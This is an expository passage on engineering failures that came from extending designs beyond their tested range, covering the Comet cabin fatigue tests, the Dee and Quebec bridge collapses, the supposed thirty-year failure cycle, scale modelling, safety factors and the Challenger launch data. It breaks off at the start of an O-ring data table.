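The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet services, and a committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely. It also considered wing fatigue, because a prototype's wing had cracked in testing at the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. De Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer did not suspect the cabin, because they thought the 18,000 test loadings had removed any doubt about it.

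BOAC modified the aircraft to deal with every cause the committee could think of, and flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April G-ALYY, on charter to South African Airways, broke up near Naples as it neared the top of its climb, killing all 21 people aboard. G-ALYY had made 900 pressurised flights.

An earlier Comet, G-ALYV, had broken up in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it, and the Cohen inquiry found no sufficient reason to disagree. In March 1954, the government's Air Safety Board had warned that this accident and the one off Elba might share a cause, but it still recommended that the Comets return to service.

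Even readers of fiction knew about metal fatigue. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the Crown's lawyer opened the Cohen inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner.

### The tank test at Farnborough

After the second accident, the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough took over the investigation. Its director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin under repeated loads. The investigators chose G-ALYU, a Comet that had made about 1,230 pressurised flights, and enclosed its cabin in a large water tank.

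The investigators filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more into the cabin to raise the pressure. With compressed air, a burst would have been as violent as a 500-pound bomb and would have destroyed the evidence, but water hardly compresses, so a burst does little damage. The water outside the cabin balanced the weight of the water inside. Jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts, and each simulated flight took about five minutes. Roughly every thousand flights, the investigators raised the pressure to 11 psi as a proof test.

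The cabin failed in late June 1954, after about 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 counting those the aircraft had already flown. A crack had spread from a rivet hole at the corner of an escape hatch near the front. The cabin burst during one of the 11 psi tests, but the inquiry thought a few more ordinary cycles would have had the same result. Algae in the water had stained the fracture, which showed that the crack had been open for several loadings before the cabin burst. Percy Walker, who headed the structures department at Farnborough, estimated that the tank result of 3,060 flights was equivalent to about 2,500 in service, because the test left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing.

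| Cabin | Pressure cycles at failure | How many times as long the test section lasted |
|---|---|---|
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 900 | 20 |
| G-ALYP, off Elba | 1,290 | 14 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 3,060 | 5.9 |
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 | – |

The lives of the three aircraft differ by up to a factor of 3.4, well within the ninefold scatter that the inquiry expected. Scatter could hardly explain a factor of 20, but it should still have made engineers careful with the result from the test section. If that section was the longest-lived of its kind, ninefold scatter would put the shortest-lived cabin at 2,000 flights, a figure that neither G-ALYP nor G-ALYY reached. Under that assumption, the test covered every Comet then flying but fell far short of guaranteeing 10,000 flights.

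Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced that fatigue had caused the accidents. He took G-ALYU's 3,000 flights as a fair average and thought it unlikely that two other aircraft would both fail at about 1,000. Walker replied that the spread was normal for highly stressed structures. Tye could not suggest another explanation and agreed that ruling out every alternative would make fatigue the most probable cause.

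The wreckage of G-ALYP gave stronger evidence. In August an Italian fishing boat recovered a piece of the cabin roof, and experts found signs of fatigue at one of its bolt holes. Paint marks and scratches on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still attached. The inquiry concluded that cabin fatigue had caused the accident off Elba. It considered the same cause at least possible for the accident near Naples, where the sea was too deep to recover the wreck.

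### Why the test section lasted so long

Using strain gauges, small sensors that measure how far metal stretches, the investigators estimated that the stress at the edge of a cut-out in G-ALYU was about 43,000 psi at working pressure. De Havilland objected that in its own test at twice that pressure (2P), the stress would then have reached 86,000 psi, about 30 per cent more than the metal's breaking strength, yet the cabin had not broken. The inquiry answered that the metal at the corners had stretched permanently.

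When the pressure fell, the surrounding skin sprang back to its original size and squeezed the stretched metal, which was now slightly too large for its place. On the next flight, the pressure had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the corner open.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. The minimum strength that Atkinson and colleagues give for the alloy implies that it stretches permanently at about 45,000 psi. The calculation assumes that the stress cannot exceed this value and that the metal behaves elastically as the pressure falls. Negative figures indicate compression.

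| Highest earlier pressure (psi) | Peak stress if the metal could not stretch permanently (psi) | Stress left after the pressure falls (psi) | Peak stress on the next normal flight (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.25 (P) | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 |
| 11 (1⅓P) | 57,000 | −12,000 | 31,000 |
| 16.5 (2P) | 86,000 | −41,000 | 2,000 |

Real aluminium hardens as it stretches, so the relief would have been smaller than this. The stress at the corner would still change by 43,000 psi on every flight, but for much of that time the metal would be in compression, which holds a crack shut. *An evaluation of the pressure proof test concept for thin sheet 2024-T3* describes a related effect in already cracked flat panels of aircraft aluminium, which lasted longer after a proof test because the overload left their cracks more tightly closed.

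By one of the inquiry's counts, De Havilland's test section had twice been loaded to twice its working pressure, while G-ALYU had never gone above 1⅓ times. Those early loadings had changed the section, so the later fatigue tests on it no longer measured the life of an ordinary Comet. The engineer Sean Brady writes that every Comet was tested at twice its working pressure before entering service, but the inquiry's figures contradict this. If every Comet had been tested that way, the fleet might well have lasted longer.

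The inquiry called the overloads at least a partial explanation. It noted that de Havilland had also closed the section's open end with a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which would have altered the stresses there. Nobody can now separate the bulkhead's effect from that of the overloads.

### Where the cracks began

Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that neither of the Comet failures investigators could trace began at a passenger window, although the popular account blames the crashes on the windows' square shape. G-ALYP's cabin probably first cracked at a corner of a small roof opening that held an aerial for the direction-finding equipment. G-ALYU's crack began at an escape hatch. The starting point on G-ALYY is unknown.

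Passenger windows were vulnerable too. De Havilland's own test had ended with a failure at a window corner, and the investigators found fatigue cracks at several of G-ALYU's windows. Atkinson and colleagues later put another Comet, G-ALYR, through 11,319 pressure cycles in a tank, repairing cracks as they went. The first crack they saw was at a passenger window, after 5,248 cycles. At all sixteen corners that cracked, the cracks began at rivet holes a short distance from the edge of the opening.

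The window corners had a radius of three inches, so the windows were not strictly square. The escape hatches had four-inch corners and about a sixth less stress, so a larger radius would have helped. But rounding the windows did not remove the problem. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later model with rounded windows that still cracked from its rivet holes under test.

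The inquiry blamed the high stress around all the cut-outs, which left too little allowance for the small flaws and holes that any cabin contains. Alfred Murphy, a professor of metallurgy, told the court that exactly where the failure started mattered much less than the general level of stress. If designers lowered that level, the cabin could tolerate ordinary variations in manufacture.

A flaw may still explain why G-ALYP failed so early. Withey examined a replica of the fracture and found a probable manufacturing defect reaching about 1.5 millimetres from the bolt hole. His crack-growth calculation gives a life of 1,272 flights, against an actual 1,290. The method is less precise than this agreement suggests, because a 10 per cent error in the size of the starting flaw would change the answer by about 15 per cent. But the direction-finding openings on G-ALYR had not cracked after more than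 11,000 cycles, which also suggests that the one on G-ALYP was unusual.

### Whether de Havilland was to blame

The Cohen inquiry found no negligence. It considered that de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice, and that nobody could blame the company for trusting the 2P test or for making little use of strain gauges. Withey likewise thinks the company was working at or beyond the limits of knowledge.

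Others have been harsher. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls reusing the overloaded section for the fatigue test a "significant misstep". A contributor to the magazine *Professional Engineering* claimed the designers could not design a simple pressure vessel. Les Bent, in *Testing the Comet*, replied that they had done more than the rules of the time required, and that those rules were still changing.

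Bent's defence is persuasive for the original design. De Havilland and its regulator both accepted the 2P rule, and the company applied it more strictly than it had to. The 1953 test is harder to defend. Robert Harper, the chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that earlier overloads might lengthen the section's life. He thought 18,000 cycles were enough to allow for this, both for the Comets then flying and for the immediate future.

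The inquiry accepted this as reasonable given what was known at the time, but Harper had no measurement of the effect's size. Testing a section that had not been overloaded earlier would have avoided the problem, and strain gauges at a window corner could have revealed the high stress there. The inquiry noted that designers could have made more use of existing methods for calculating stress in cabins.

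### Separate specimens and structures that tolerate cracks

During the inquiry, the Air Registration Board announced that the maker of a new type would have to provide at least two airframes, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, a British rule of July 1956 required makers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. The Press reported in November 1954 that one witness also wanted laboratory tests on about six copies of each vulnerable part. Testing several copies would show some of the variation between specimens that a single test would miss.

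A test on a fresh specimen can still overestimate fatigue life if the loading is too simple. Atkinson and colleagues applied only cabin pressure to G-ALYR, whereas the earlier test on G-ALYU also bent the wings to imitate gusts. G-ALYR lasted about twice as many cycles before its first failure, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. The researchers concluded that the usual simplifications in full-scale fatigue tests tend to overstate life in service.

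The United States Air Force learned about fatigue separately, from the B-47 bomber. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports that the Air Force had accepted the B-47 after static tests alone. Four B-47s broke up from fatigue within a month in 1958, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flying hours. The Air Force then had to inspect and repair more than 1,600 aircraft and started a permanent programme of structural testing.

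Designers also changed what they expected of a structure. The Comet was a *safe-life* design, meant to reach a set age without significant cracks. Inspectors had little chance of catching a crack that came early. In G-ALYR, a crack was already about 90 per cent of the way through its life by the time it was a quarter of an inch long. The investigators found such cracks only because they knew where to look and had stripped off the paint.

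In the late 1950s, airliner makers adopted *fail-safe* design, which gives each load more than one path so that the structure can still bear its loads with a crack long enough for inspectors to see. Wanhill and colleagues explain that the Comet's cabin could have survived quite long cracks midway between the frame notches that the lengthwise ribs passed through, but not such cracks along the line of the notches. Metal straps across that line could have stopped the cracks.

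De Havilland gave the later Comets thicker skin and redesigned cut-outs to reduce stress. The Comet 4 began the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958. By then Boeing's larger 707, a fail-safe design, was ready to enter service.

Fail-safe design also had limits. In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail to fatigue, and in 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its cabin when many small cracks along a joint merged. Engineers now design most airliner structures to be *damage-tolerant*, which means they work out how large a crack the structure can survive and schedule inspections to find cracks before they reach that size.

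Wanhill and colleagues add that regulators at first did not require full-scale tests of fail-safe designs. Regulators later required these tests for some new aircraft but exempted others derived from types that had already passed, a practice known as "grandfathering". Makers must now test derivative designs as well as original ones.

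## The Dee and Quebec bridges and the search for a pattern

Regulators who exempted derivative airliners from full-scale tests assumed that a proven design would remain sound after its makers modified it. Railway engineers had made the same assumption when they built longer versions of bridge types that had worked. One, a cast-iron girder bridge over the River Dee, fell in 1847, and another, a steel bridge at Quebec, fell in 1907. The two collapses later became part of the evidence for a claim that major bridge failures recur about every thirty years.

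### The trussed girders of the Dee Bridge

A load on a beam squeezes its top and stretches its bottom. Cast iron resists squeezing much better than stretching, so makers gave cast-iron girders a much larger flange, or edge strip, at the bottom than at the top. Foundries seldom cast beams longer than about 30 feet. For longer railway spans, engineers in the 1840s bolted several castings end to end and added tie bars of wrought iron, which resists stretching much better. They called the result a trussed girder.

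Robert Stephenson, one of Britain's leading railway engineers, used trussed girders to cross the Dee at Chester. Velez (2013), in *Design Complacency*, reports that Stephenson first planned five arched spans on masonry piers, but engineers doubted that the riverbed could support them. He changed to three spans of 98 feet, nearly 10 feet longer than any existing trussed girder. Bending from an evenly spread load grows with the square of the span, so this modest increase in length raised it by nearly a quarter.

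Stephenson's strength formula came from tests on much shorter girders, loaded at the centre. The cast iron alone had a factor of safety of about 1.5. He relied on the ties to raise that factor but could not calculate by how much.

The ties may have weakened the girder instead. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* explains that they ended at brackets on top of the girder, so their pull acted well above its middle line and bent it in the same direction as a train did. The government's investigators thought the ties went slack as the girder sagged. Either way, the ties did not provide the strength Stephenson expected.

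The formula also omitted twisting. The deck rested on the inner edge of each girder's bottom flange, so a train twisted the girder as well as bending it. According to the engineer Sean Brady, the girder failed by buckling, in which the top of a beam bows sideways under compression and the beam twists over. Peter Lewis and Colin Gagg, who also argued for fatigue at the Tay, think fatigue cracks grew from a decorative moulding in the corner of the girder. They bent a plastic model of the girder and found that stress concentrated at the moulding. If the girder buckled, its extra length mattered a great deal, because a longer beam of the same section buckles more easily, but fatigue from the moulding could have broken a shorter girder too.

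Charles Pasley, the government's inspector general of railways, approved the Dee bridge in October 1846. Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), quotes the historian James Sutherland, who found that Pasley opposed this form of trussing and "virtually admitted" approving the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to work. At an opening ceremony, three coupled trains weighing about 90 tons crossed it safely.

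There were warnings. One girder cracked before the bridge was finished. Stephenson blamed a casting fault and replaced it. Painters working underneath measured sags of three to five inches under passenger trains, whereas the foundry's tests with a stationary load had produced no more than two and a half inches.

On 24 May 1847, Stephenson had workers cover the Dee bridge's timber deck with five inches of broken stone because he worried that hot cinders would set fire to it. Most accounts put the stone's weight at 18 tons, though a witness at the inquest said 25. That evening a girder broke under a passenger train, and five people died.

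The witness, Henry Robertson, calculated that a pair of girders could safely carry the equivalent of 37 tons at the centre. By his figures, with a locomotive on the span, they carried about 42 tons before the stone was added and 54 tons afterwards. But the customary rule set the safe load at no more than a third of the breaking load, so the pair should have held at least 111 tons. Robertson thought the movement of the train and the bridge accounted for much of the difference between 54 and 111 tons. Buckling or fatigue could also explain it, since his formula allowed for neither.

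Stephenson blamed a derailment, and several eminent engineers supported him, but the jury found the girder too weak. The jury had heard that more than a hundred similar bridges were in use or under construction, and considered them all unsafe, "more or less in proportion to the span". A month after the collapse, Hansard recorded the railway commissioners' view that engineers had enough experience of cast iron under steady pressure, but that its use in railway bridges needed further experiments.

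### The compression members at Quebec

Each half of a cantilever bridge balances on a pier like a seesaw. One arm extends over the river, and anchors hold down the arm on the landward side. A shorter span hangs between the tips of the two river arms. The weight stretches the members along the top and squeezes those along the bottom, called the lower chords. Both effects are most severe near the piers.

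The Forth Bridge in Scotland, with spans of 1,710 feet, made cantilever bridges popular for heavy railways. Griggs writes in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* that the bridge over the St Lawrence was to span 1,600 feet until Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, recommended 1,800 to save time and money on the piers. That was only 5 per cent longer than the Forth's spans, but the Forth's engineers had used solid-walled compression members. Those at Quebec were latticed, with diagonal bars joining their separate parts, and the designers had experience with such members only on much smaller bridges.

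Their first mistake was in estimating the weight. A designer has to know what a bridge weighs before deciding how thick to make its members, but the weight depends on the thickness. Designers therefore guess the weight, size the members, recalculate the weight from those sizes and repeat until the figures agree. On ordinary bridges, experience made the first guess accurate enough that they could often skip the repetition. Peter Szlapka of the Phoenix Bridge Company skipped it at Quebec, where the bridge's own weight caused about two-thirds of the stress in the main members. Griggs reports that Szlapka had not increased the weight estimate for part of the bridge when the span grew from 1,600 feet to 1,800.

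In April 1904 Szlapka expected the bridge to weigh about 62.7 million pounds. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) puts the weight at 73.3 million pounds, based on the finished drawings, which is 17 per cent more. It finds that the extra weight raised the stress in the main chords near the piers by fully 10 per cent. Cooper learned of the error in early 1906, after workers had put up part of the bridge. He judged the extra stress safe and let them continue. The commission thought the error would have been serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been properly designed.

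The first chord to fail in the Quebec Bridge, A9L, was 57 feet long and made of four upright steel ribs, each about four and a half feet deep and less than four inches thick. Latticing joined the ribs so that they would act as one thick column. By Euler's formula, a plain plate as long and thick as one rib, with its ends free to turn, would buckle sideways at about 700 psi. Cooper allowed stresses of up to 24,000 psi in the bridge, so the chord's strength depended almost entirely on the latticing.

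Engineers had no accepted theory for sizing the latticing. The Royal Commission's appendix *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) describes the details of ordinary latticed columns as "designed entirely by practical rules". These rules had worked for 25 years. At Quebec, the designers gave chord A9L, which had a steel cross-section of 781 square inches, the same latticing as a chord with 301. The largest column in the 176 tests the commission compiled had less than 33 square inches, about a twenty-fourth of A9L's area.

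Cooper also reduced the margin. According to Griggs, the usual limit on stress was 16,000 psi, but Cooper allowed 21,000 under normal loads and 24,000 under extreme ones. The commission suspected that the built-up plates stopped behaving elastically not much above 27,000 psi, which left a margin of about an eighth under extreme loads. The error in the weight would have used up most of that margin.

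The designers could have tested a large latticed column. Phoenix's sister company owned the most powerful compression-testing machine in the world, and Phoenix's president had ordered that any special test the engineers advised be made. They ran 78 tests on eye-bars, which work in tension, but none on the compression chords. The company built a one-third-scale model of A9L and broke it in the machine only after the collapse. An independent reviewer might have asked for such a test earlier, but Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* reports that Cooper refused a review of his work because it would make him a subordinate.

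In August 1907 Cooper's inspector at the site, Norman McLure, reported that ribs in the lower chords were bending. Phoenix's chief engineer thought the bending had happened in the workshop, while Cooper suggested that something had struck the steel during construction. McLure then found a rib of chord A9L two and a quarter inches out of line, up from three-quarters of an inch little more than a week before. He went to New York and on 29 August persuaded Cooper, who told him to telegraph the company to stop work. The bridge fell late that afternoon, killing 75 workers.

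The commission attributed the collapse to errors of judgement by Szlapka and Cooper, not to neglect or a wish to save money. It found that nobody involved in the design had fully appreciated the size of the task or how little data they had. It also concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns to build such a bridge economically, but that they could have built a safe one with considerably more metal.

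### Sibly and Walker's thirty-year interval

Paul Sibly studied failures due to "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures to fit new situations" in his 1977 doctoral thesis at the University of London, *The Prediction of Structural Failures*. His four main cases were the Dee, Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges. He and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, also published a paper that year. Brady says they examined 143 accidents for it.

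They noticed that the four collapses, in 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940, were roughly thirty years apart. Two more followed in 1970, at Milford Haven in Wales and at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, Australia. Both were box girders, long hollow beams of thin steel plate, and both fell during construction. Slight distortions and stresses left over from welding made the plates buckle.

Sibly and Walker argued that the engineers had made their bridges as strong as accepted methods required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in the small, early bridges of a type became decisive in larger ones, as buckling does in longer steel columns.

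*Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* lists the conditions that Sibly found before the collapses: longer spans, greater slenderness, more confidence in analysis, and lower factors of safety. Usually several occurred together. Quebec had a record span, unprecedented stresses, and a designer who trusted his estimate too much to check it. The Tay Bridge fits this pattern less well, because none of its spans was a record and its lugs were weak as a result of saving money on a detail that had worked before.

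Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next. The engineers who develop a type of bridge know what its design method assumes, but their successors may learn the method without the assumptions. Sibly and Walker offered the thirty-year interval only as a point for discussion.

### Petroski's forecast for 2000

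Petroski, who made the thirty-year pattern widely known, thinks success leads engineers into failure. Designers encouraged by a run of sound bridges build longer and lighter ones until one collapses. Engineers then become cautious and often adopt a new type of bridge, which they work out from first principles because it has no track record. The new type succeeds because of that care, becomes routine, and the cycle begins again.

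In Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, he illustrated this with the *Titanic*. If the ship had missed the iceberg, he said, people would have called it a great design, built bigger liners and perhaps left out the lifeboats. Missing the iceberg would have improved the ship's record without making its hull any safer. The inspector's decision at the Dee is good evidence that engineers reason this way. Quebec supports the account less directly, since the commission found that Cooper's record justified the trust people placed in him.

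In 1993 Petroski used the pattern to predict that the next major failure would come around 2000. He thought it would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running directly to the towers. In an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, he explains that engineers first intended the type for spans of no more than 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet. Cables on several of these bridges were also vibrating unexpectedly, often in rain and wind. At China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, they swung from side to side by as much as four feet.

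No completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed by 2004, when Petroski reviewed the forecast. Engineers had controlled the vibrations with dampers, devices that absorb the energy of motion. Petroski proposed that two footbridges had continued the pattern instead: the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, which closed on its opening day in 1999, and the London Millennium Bridge, which closed three days after opening in June 2000. Both had swayed sideways under crowds, but neither fell. The London bridge reopened in February 2002 with equipment to control the motion.

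A walker presses down on the deck at every step but pushes it left and right on alternate steps, so the sideways push has half the frequency of the footfalls. Designers had allowed for the vertical force and ignored the sideways one, which had caused no trouble on earlier footbridges. These two bridges had a natural sideways frequency close to that of the sideways push. In Petroski's account, once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Before the Solferino opened, testers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to expose such weaknesses, but did not discover the problem.

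Counting the Millennium Bridge weakens the thirty-year claim. Petroski had forecast a dramatic failure, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, but then accepted the temporary closure of a different type of bridge. By such loose standards, almost any fifteen-year period would contain something that fits. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". Brady reports that Petroski later excluded the collapse because it was caused by undersized connecting plates rather than a new type of behaviour.

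The footbridges do support Sibly and Walker's other idea, which doesn't depend on a timetable, that an effect too small to notice in one design can dominate the next. Petroski expects the next test of the cycle around 2030 and still considers cable-stayed bridges the most likely to fail. For the test to be fair, he would have to specify in advance the range of dates and the severity of failure that count.

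### Testing the pattern for selection

The five dates in Sibly and Walker's series look impressively regular at first. The four gaps between them are all between 28 and 33 years. If the first and last dates were fixed at 1847 and 1970 and the other three fell at random, all four gaps would be in that range only about once in 4,000 tries.

But a researcher with more accidents to choose from can easily find a regular series. Thirty accidents scattered at random between those years contain 4,060 possible sets of three, so on average about one set would be as regular as Sibly and Walker's. They started with 143 accidents, though some may not have involved bridges or may have happened outside that period. They selected cases for the kind of failure, and nothing suggests that they looked for convenient dates, but they had to judge which accidents were major and which bridges belonged to an established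 type. Their series omits the 1876 bridge collapse at Ashtabula, Ohio, which killed about 92 people, more than any collapse they included.

A larger problem is that the series contains only failures. To learn whether extrapolation is dangerous, a researcher would have to count all the bridges that exceeded the previous limits of their type, along with how many of them fell. Stephenson's own Britannia Bridge, which opened three years after the Dee collapse with spans more than four times as long, did not collapse. Neither did the George Washington Bridge, whose span exceeded the previous record by far more than Quebec's did. Longer spans and growing confidence preceded these successes too, so Sibly's four conditions cannot by themselves predict which bridges will fall.

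Blockley's *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977) took a more statistical approach. He listed statements about the causes of structural failure, judged how far each applied to 23 major accidents and one existing structure, and ranked the accidents by how inevitable they had been. He found that human error was the dominant cause. His scores were subjective, and one surviving structure is too few for a comparison, so his study cannot show how often extrapolation succeeds either.

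The steamboat figures are the only ones here that measure failures relative to the amount of use. They show that a technology can move beyond its tested range and still become safer overall as people learn from its accidents.

### The cases compared

| Case | Rule | Tested range | What changed | What the rule omitted | Warnings | Did the missing science exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler shells, from about 1800 | Plate and shapes that had held steam would go on holding it | Up to about 15 psi | Pressures of 50 to 200 psi | Corrosion, overheating and weak seams | Watt's objections; repeated explosions | Partly; experiments in the 1830s supplied much of it |
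| Boiler flues, to 1858 | Length does not affect strength | Shells with pressure inside | Long tubes with pressure outside | Buckling | Long flues lost their shape in tests | For columns, but not for tubes |
| Dee Bridge, 1847 | A formula for short girders, with ties for extra strength | Trussed spans under about 90 ft | 98 ft spans; added stone | Twisting, sideways buckling and fatigue | A cracked girder; large sags | Partly; critics saw the fault in the ties |
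| Tay Bridge, 1879 | Allow 10 lb per sq ft for wind | Advice for a 1,600 ft span | 245 ft spans on narrow piers | Gusts that cover a whole span | Loose ties; swaying piers | Yes; foreign engineers allowed 40 to 50 lb |
| Quebec Bridge, 1907 | Practical rules for latticing; weight estimated from experience | Columns under 33 sq in | A chord of 781 sq in; higher stresses | Weak latticing; the true weight | Ribs that bent further each week | For the weight, yes; for the latticing, no, but a test was possible |
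| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | A deck stiff enough for traffic and steady wind is safe | Wider, deeper or heavier decks | A narrow deck with 8 ft girders | Flutter | Earlier storm failures; constant movement | For aircraft wings, but not for bridge decks |
| Comet, 1954 | A cabin that survives twice its working pressure will not fail from fatigue | Cabins at lower pressure | Higher pressure and stress over many flights | Crack growth; the effect of overloads on the test section | Fatigue in wings; a crack in the 1953 test | Mostly; engineers had studied fatigue for a century |
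| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Design footbridges for vertical footfalls | Footbridges that did not respond to sideways steps | A long, shallow span with a sideways frequency close to walking | The sideways push of crowds | Crowds had swayed road bridges in 1975 and 1987, and the Solferino in 1999 | Partly; engineers had seen the effect but treated it as an anomaly |

The warning listed in every row does not show that engineers could have predicted the failures, because investigators search the history of a wreck far more thoroughly than anyone searches the history of a bridge that stands. Cable-stayed bridges showed similar warning signs in the 1990s, and their owners fitted dampers and kept the bridges open. McLure's measurements at Quebec were more useful than most warnings because they showed a bend that tripled in little more than a week under a growing load. Phoenix's chief engineer believed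 the bend was an old fault from the workshop, which a single measurement could not have ruled out, but such a fault would not have kept growing.

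## How engineers extend a design beyond experience

Every record-breaking bridge goes beyond the tested range of earlier ones, and most stand. The George Washington Bridge in New York nearly doubled the record span and has carried traffic since 1931.

### The George Washington Bridge

Petroski notes in *Success Through Failure* that the longest suspension span grew by less than 10 per cent between the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 and the Benjamin Franklin Bridge of 1926. According to the engineering profile *George Washington Bridge*, the George Washington Bridge in New York later raised the record from 564 metres (1,850 feet), held by the Ambassador Bridge in Detroit, to 1,067 metres (3,500 feet). That is an increase of 89 per cent, though Petroski gives 95 per cent.

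The deck was also unusually shallow. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* reports that Ammann, the designer, made its depth 1/350 of the span instead of the usual 1/60. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had the same ratio, so an engineer who compared only depth and span would have expected the two decks to behave alike.

But the New York bridge was much heavier. A description written before it opened, reprinted by PDHonline, gives the weight hanging from the cables as 90,000 tons. That is about 38,000 pounds per foot over the bridge's 4,760 feet, more than six times the weight per foot at Tacoma, which was about 5,700 pounds. The description covers the bridge as planned, with railway tracks, so the single-deck bridge that opened in 1931 was somewhat lighter.

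If two suspension bridges have the same ratio of sag to span, and one has 6.6 times the weight per foot and 1.25 times the span of the other, its cables have about eight times the pull, according to the formula H = wL²/8d. Traffic then changes the shape of its cables much less. Ammann had learned this principle from his professor in Zurich, Wilhelm Ritter. The French engineer Claude Navier had observed in 1823 that longer and heavier spans need less deck stiffness.

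The bridge's weight also made it hard for the wind to move, which Petroski considers a large part of its success. Navier's principle is about stiffness under traffic, so Ammann may have gained some of this protection from wind by luck. Later designers who put shallow decks on light, narrow bridges did not have that protection.

Ammann's bridge also had strength in reserve. He relied on deflection theory, which STRUCTURE magazine (2014) describes as largely untested at the time, but he designed the bridge to carry a second deck. That deck didn't open until 1962, so the bridge carried less than its intended load for three decades.

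### What a small model can predict

Ritter had also taught Ammann to test models and compare the results with calculations. Engineers use *dimensional analysis* to find out when a model's results apply to the full-sized object. They list every quantity that affects the result, such as length, speed, density and stiffness, and combine these into ratios whose units cancel. If every ratio has the same value for the model and the full-sized object, the two behave alike. The wind-tunnel tests for bridge decks rely on one such ratio, U/(fB).

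Often the ratios cannot all match. Suppose engineers want to know the drag on a ship 100 metres long that travels at 10 metres per second, and they tow a model 4 metres long. Two ratios matter, where V is speed, L is length, g is the strength of gravity and ν measures how easily the water's internal friction slows its flow:

- V²/(gL), the Froude number, which governs the waves
- VL/ν, the Reynolds number, which governs friction

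The model is 25 times shorter than the full-size ship, which travels at 10 metres per second. To match the ship's Froude number, the model's speed must be √25 = 5 times lower, or 2 metres per second. To match its Reynolds number in the same water, the model's speed must be 25 times higher, or 250 metres per second. Engineers cannot tow the model at both speeds at once, and matching both numbers in a single test would require a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity.

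In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude used models to estimate the resistance of full-sized ships. He towed each model at the speed that made its waves proportional to the ship's, estimated friction separately by towing planks, and combined the two results. The friction estimate relied on an empirical rule that had its own tested range.

Gravity causes a similar problem for structures, because a one-tenth-scale model bears too little stress from its own weight. Engineers can correct this by hanging extra weights on the model or by spinning it in a centrifuge that produces ten times normal gravity.

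Hulls and tubes under outside pressure are easier to model. Their collapsing pressure depends on the material and on ratios such as thickness to diameter and length to diameter, so an exact copy at any size should collapse at the same pressure. Fairbairn's formula for boiler flues breaks this rule. Increasing every dimension tenfold multiplies the predicted pressure by 10^(2.19 − 2), or about 1.55, although none of the ratios has changed. An engineer could have seen from this, without testing any large flues, that the formula could not hold for tubes of every size.

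The method depends on a complete list of the quantities that matter. If engineers leave one out, they can match every ratio they know about and still get a misleading result. Real materials also contain features, such as bubbles in a layer of glue, that do not shrink when a builder makes a smaller copy.

### What a factor of safety covers

Suppose a part has an average strength of 200 tonnes and carries an average load of 100, so its factor of safety is 2. Both figures vary, with standard deviations (a measure of typical scatter) of 20 tonnes for strength and 10 for load. If both follow a bell curve, strength exceeds load by 100 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 tonnes. The part fails only if the difference falls at least about 4.5 standard deviations below its average, which happens about four times in a million.

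Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that the engineer has overlooked a failure mode that halves the average strength. If that failure mode exists, average strength equals average load and the part fails half the time. The overall chance of failure is at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200, which is more than a thousand times the chance from scatter alone.

More precise measurements of load and strength would hardly change that result. A larger safety factor would help only if the extra material also strengthened the part against the overlooked failure mode. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration, because engineers cannot directly measure the chance that they have missed something.

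### The *Challenger* launch

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. On 28 January 1986 hot gas leaked through a joint on the shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The forecast temperature for the launch was about 31°F (−1°C), while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C).

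A University of Waterloo handout describes a three-hour teleconference the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, a limit that would have kept the shuttle within its tested range. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

The engineers had presented a plot of O-ring damage against temperature that showed only the seven flights with damage. As the statistics chapter *Case study* explains, they left out the others because they thought flights without damage held no information about temperature. Among the seven, the coldest flight had two damaged rings, but so did one at 75°F, and the plot showed no clear trend. Hancock (2020), in *Case Study*, reprints the data for all 23 flights, which look very different:

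| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
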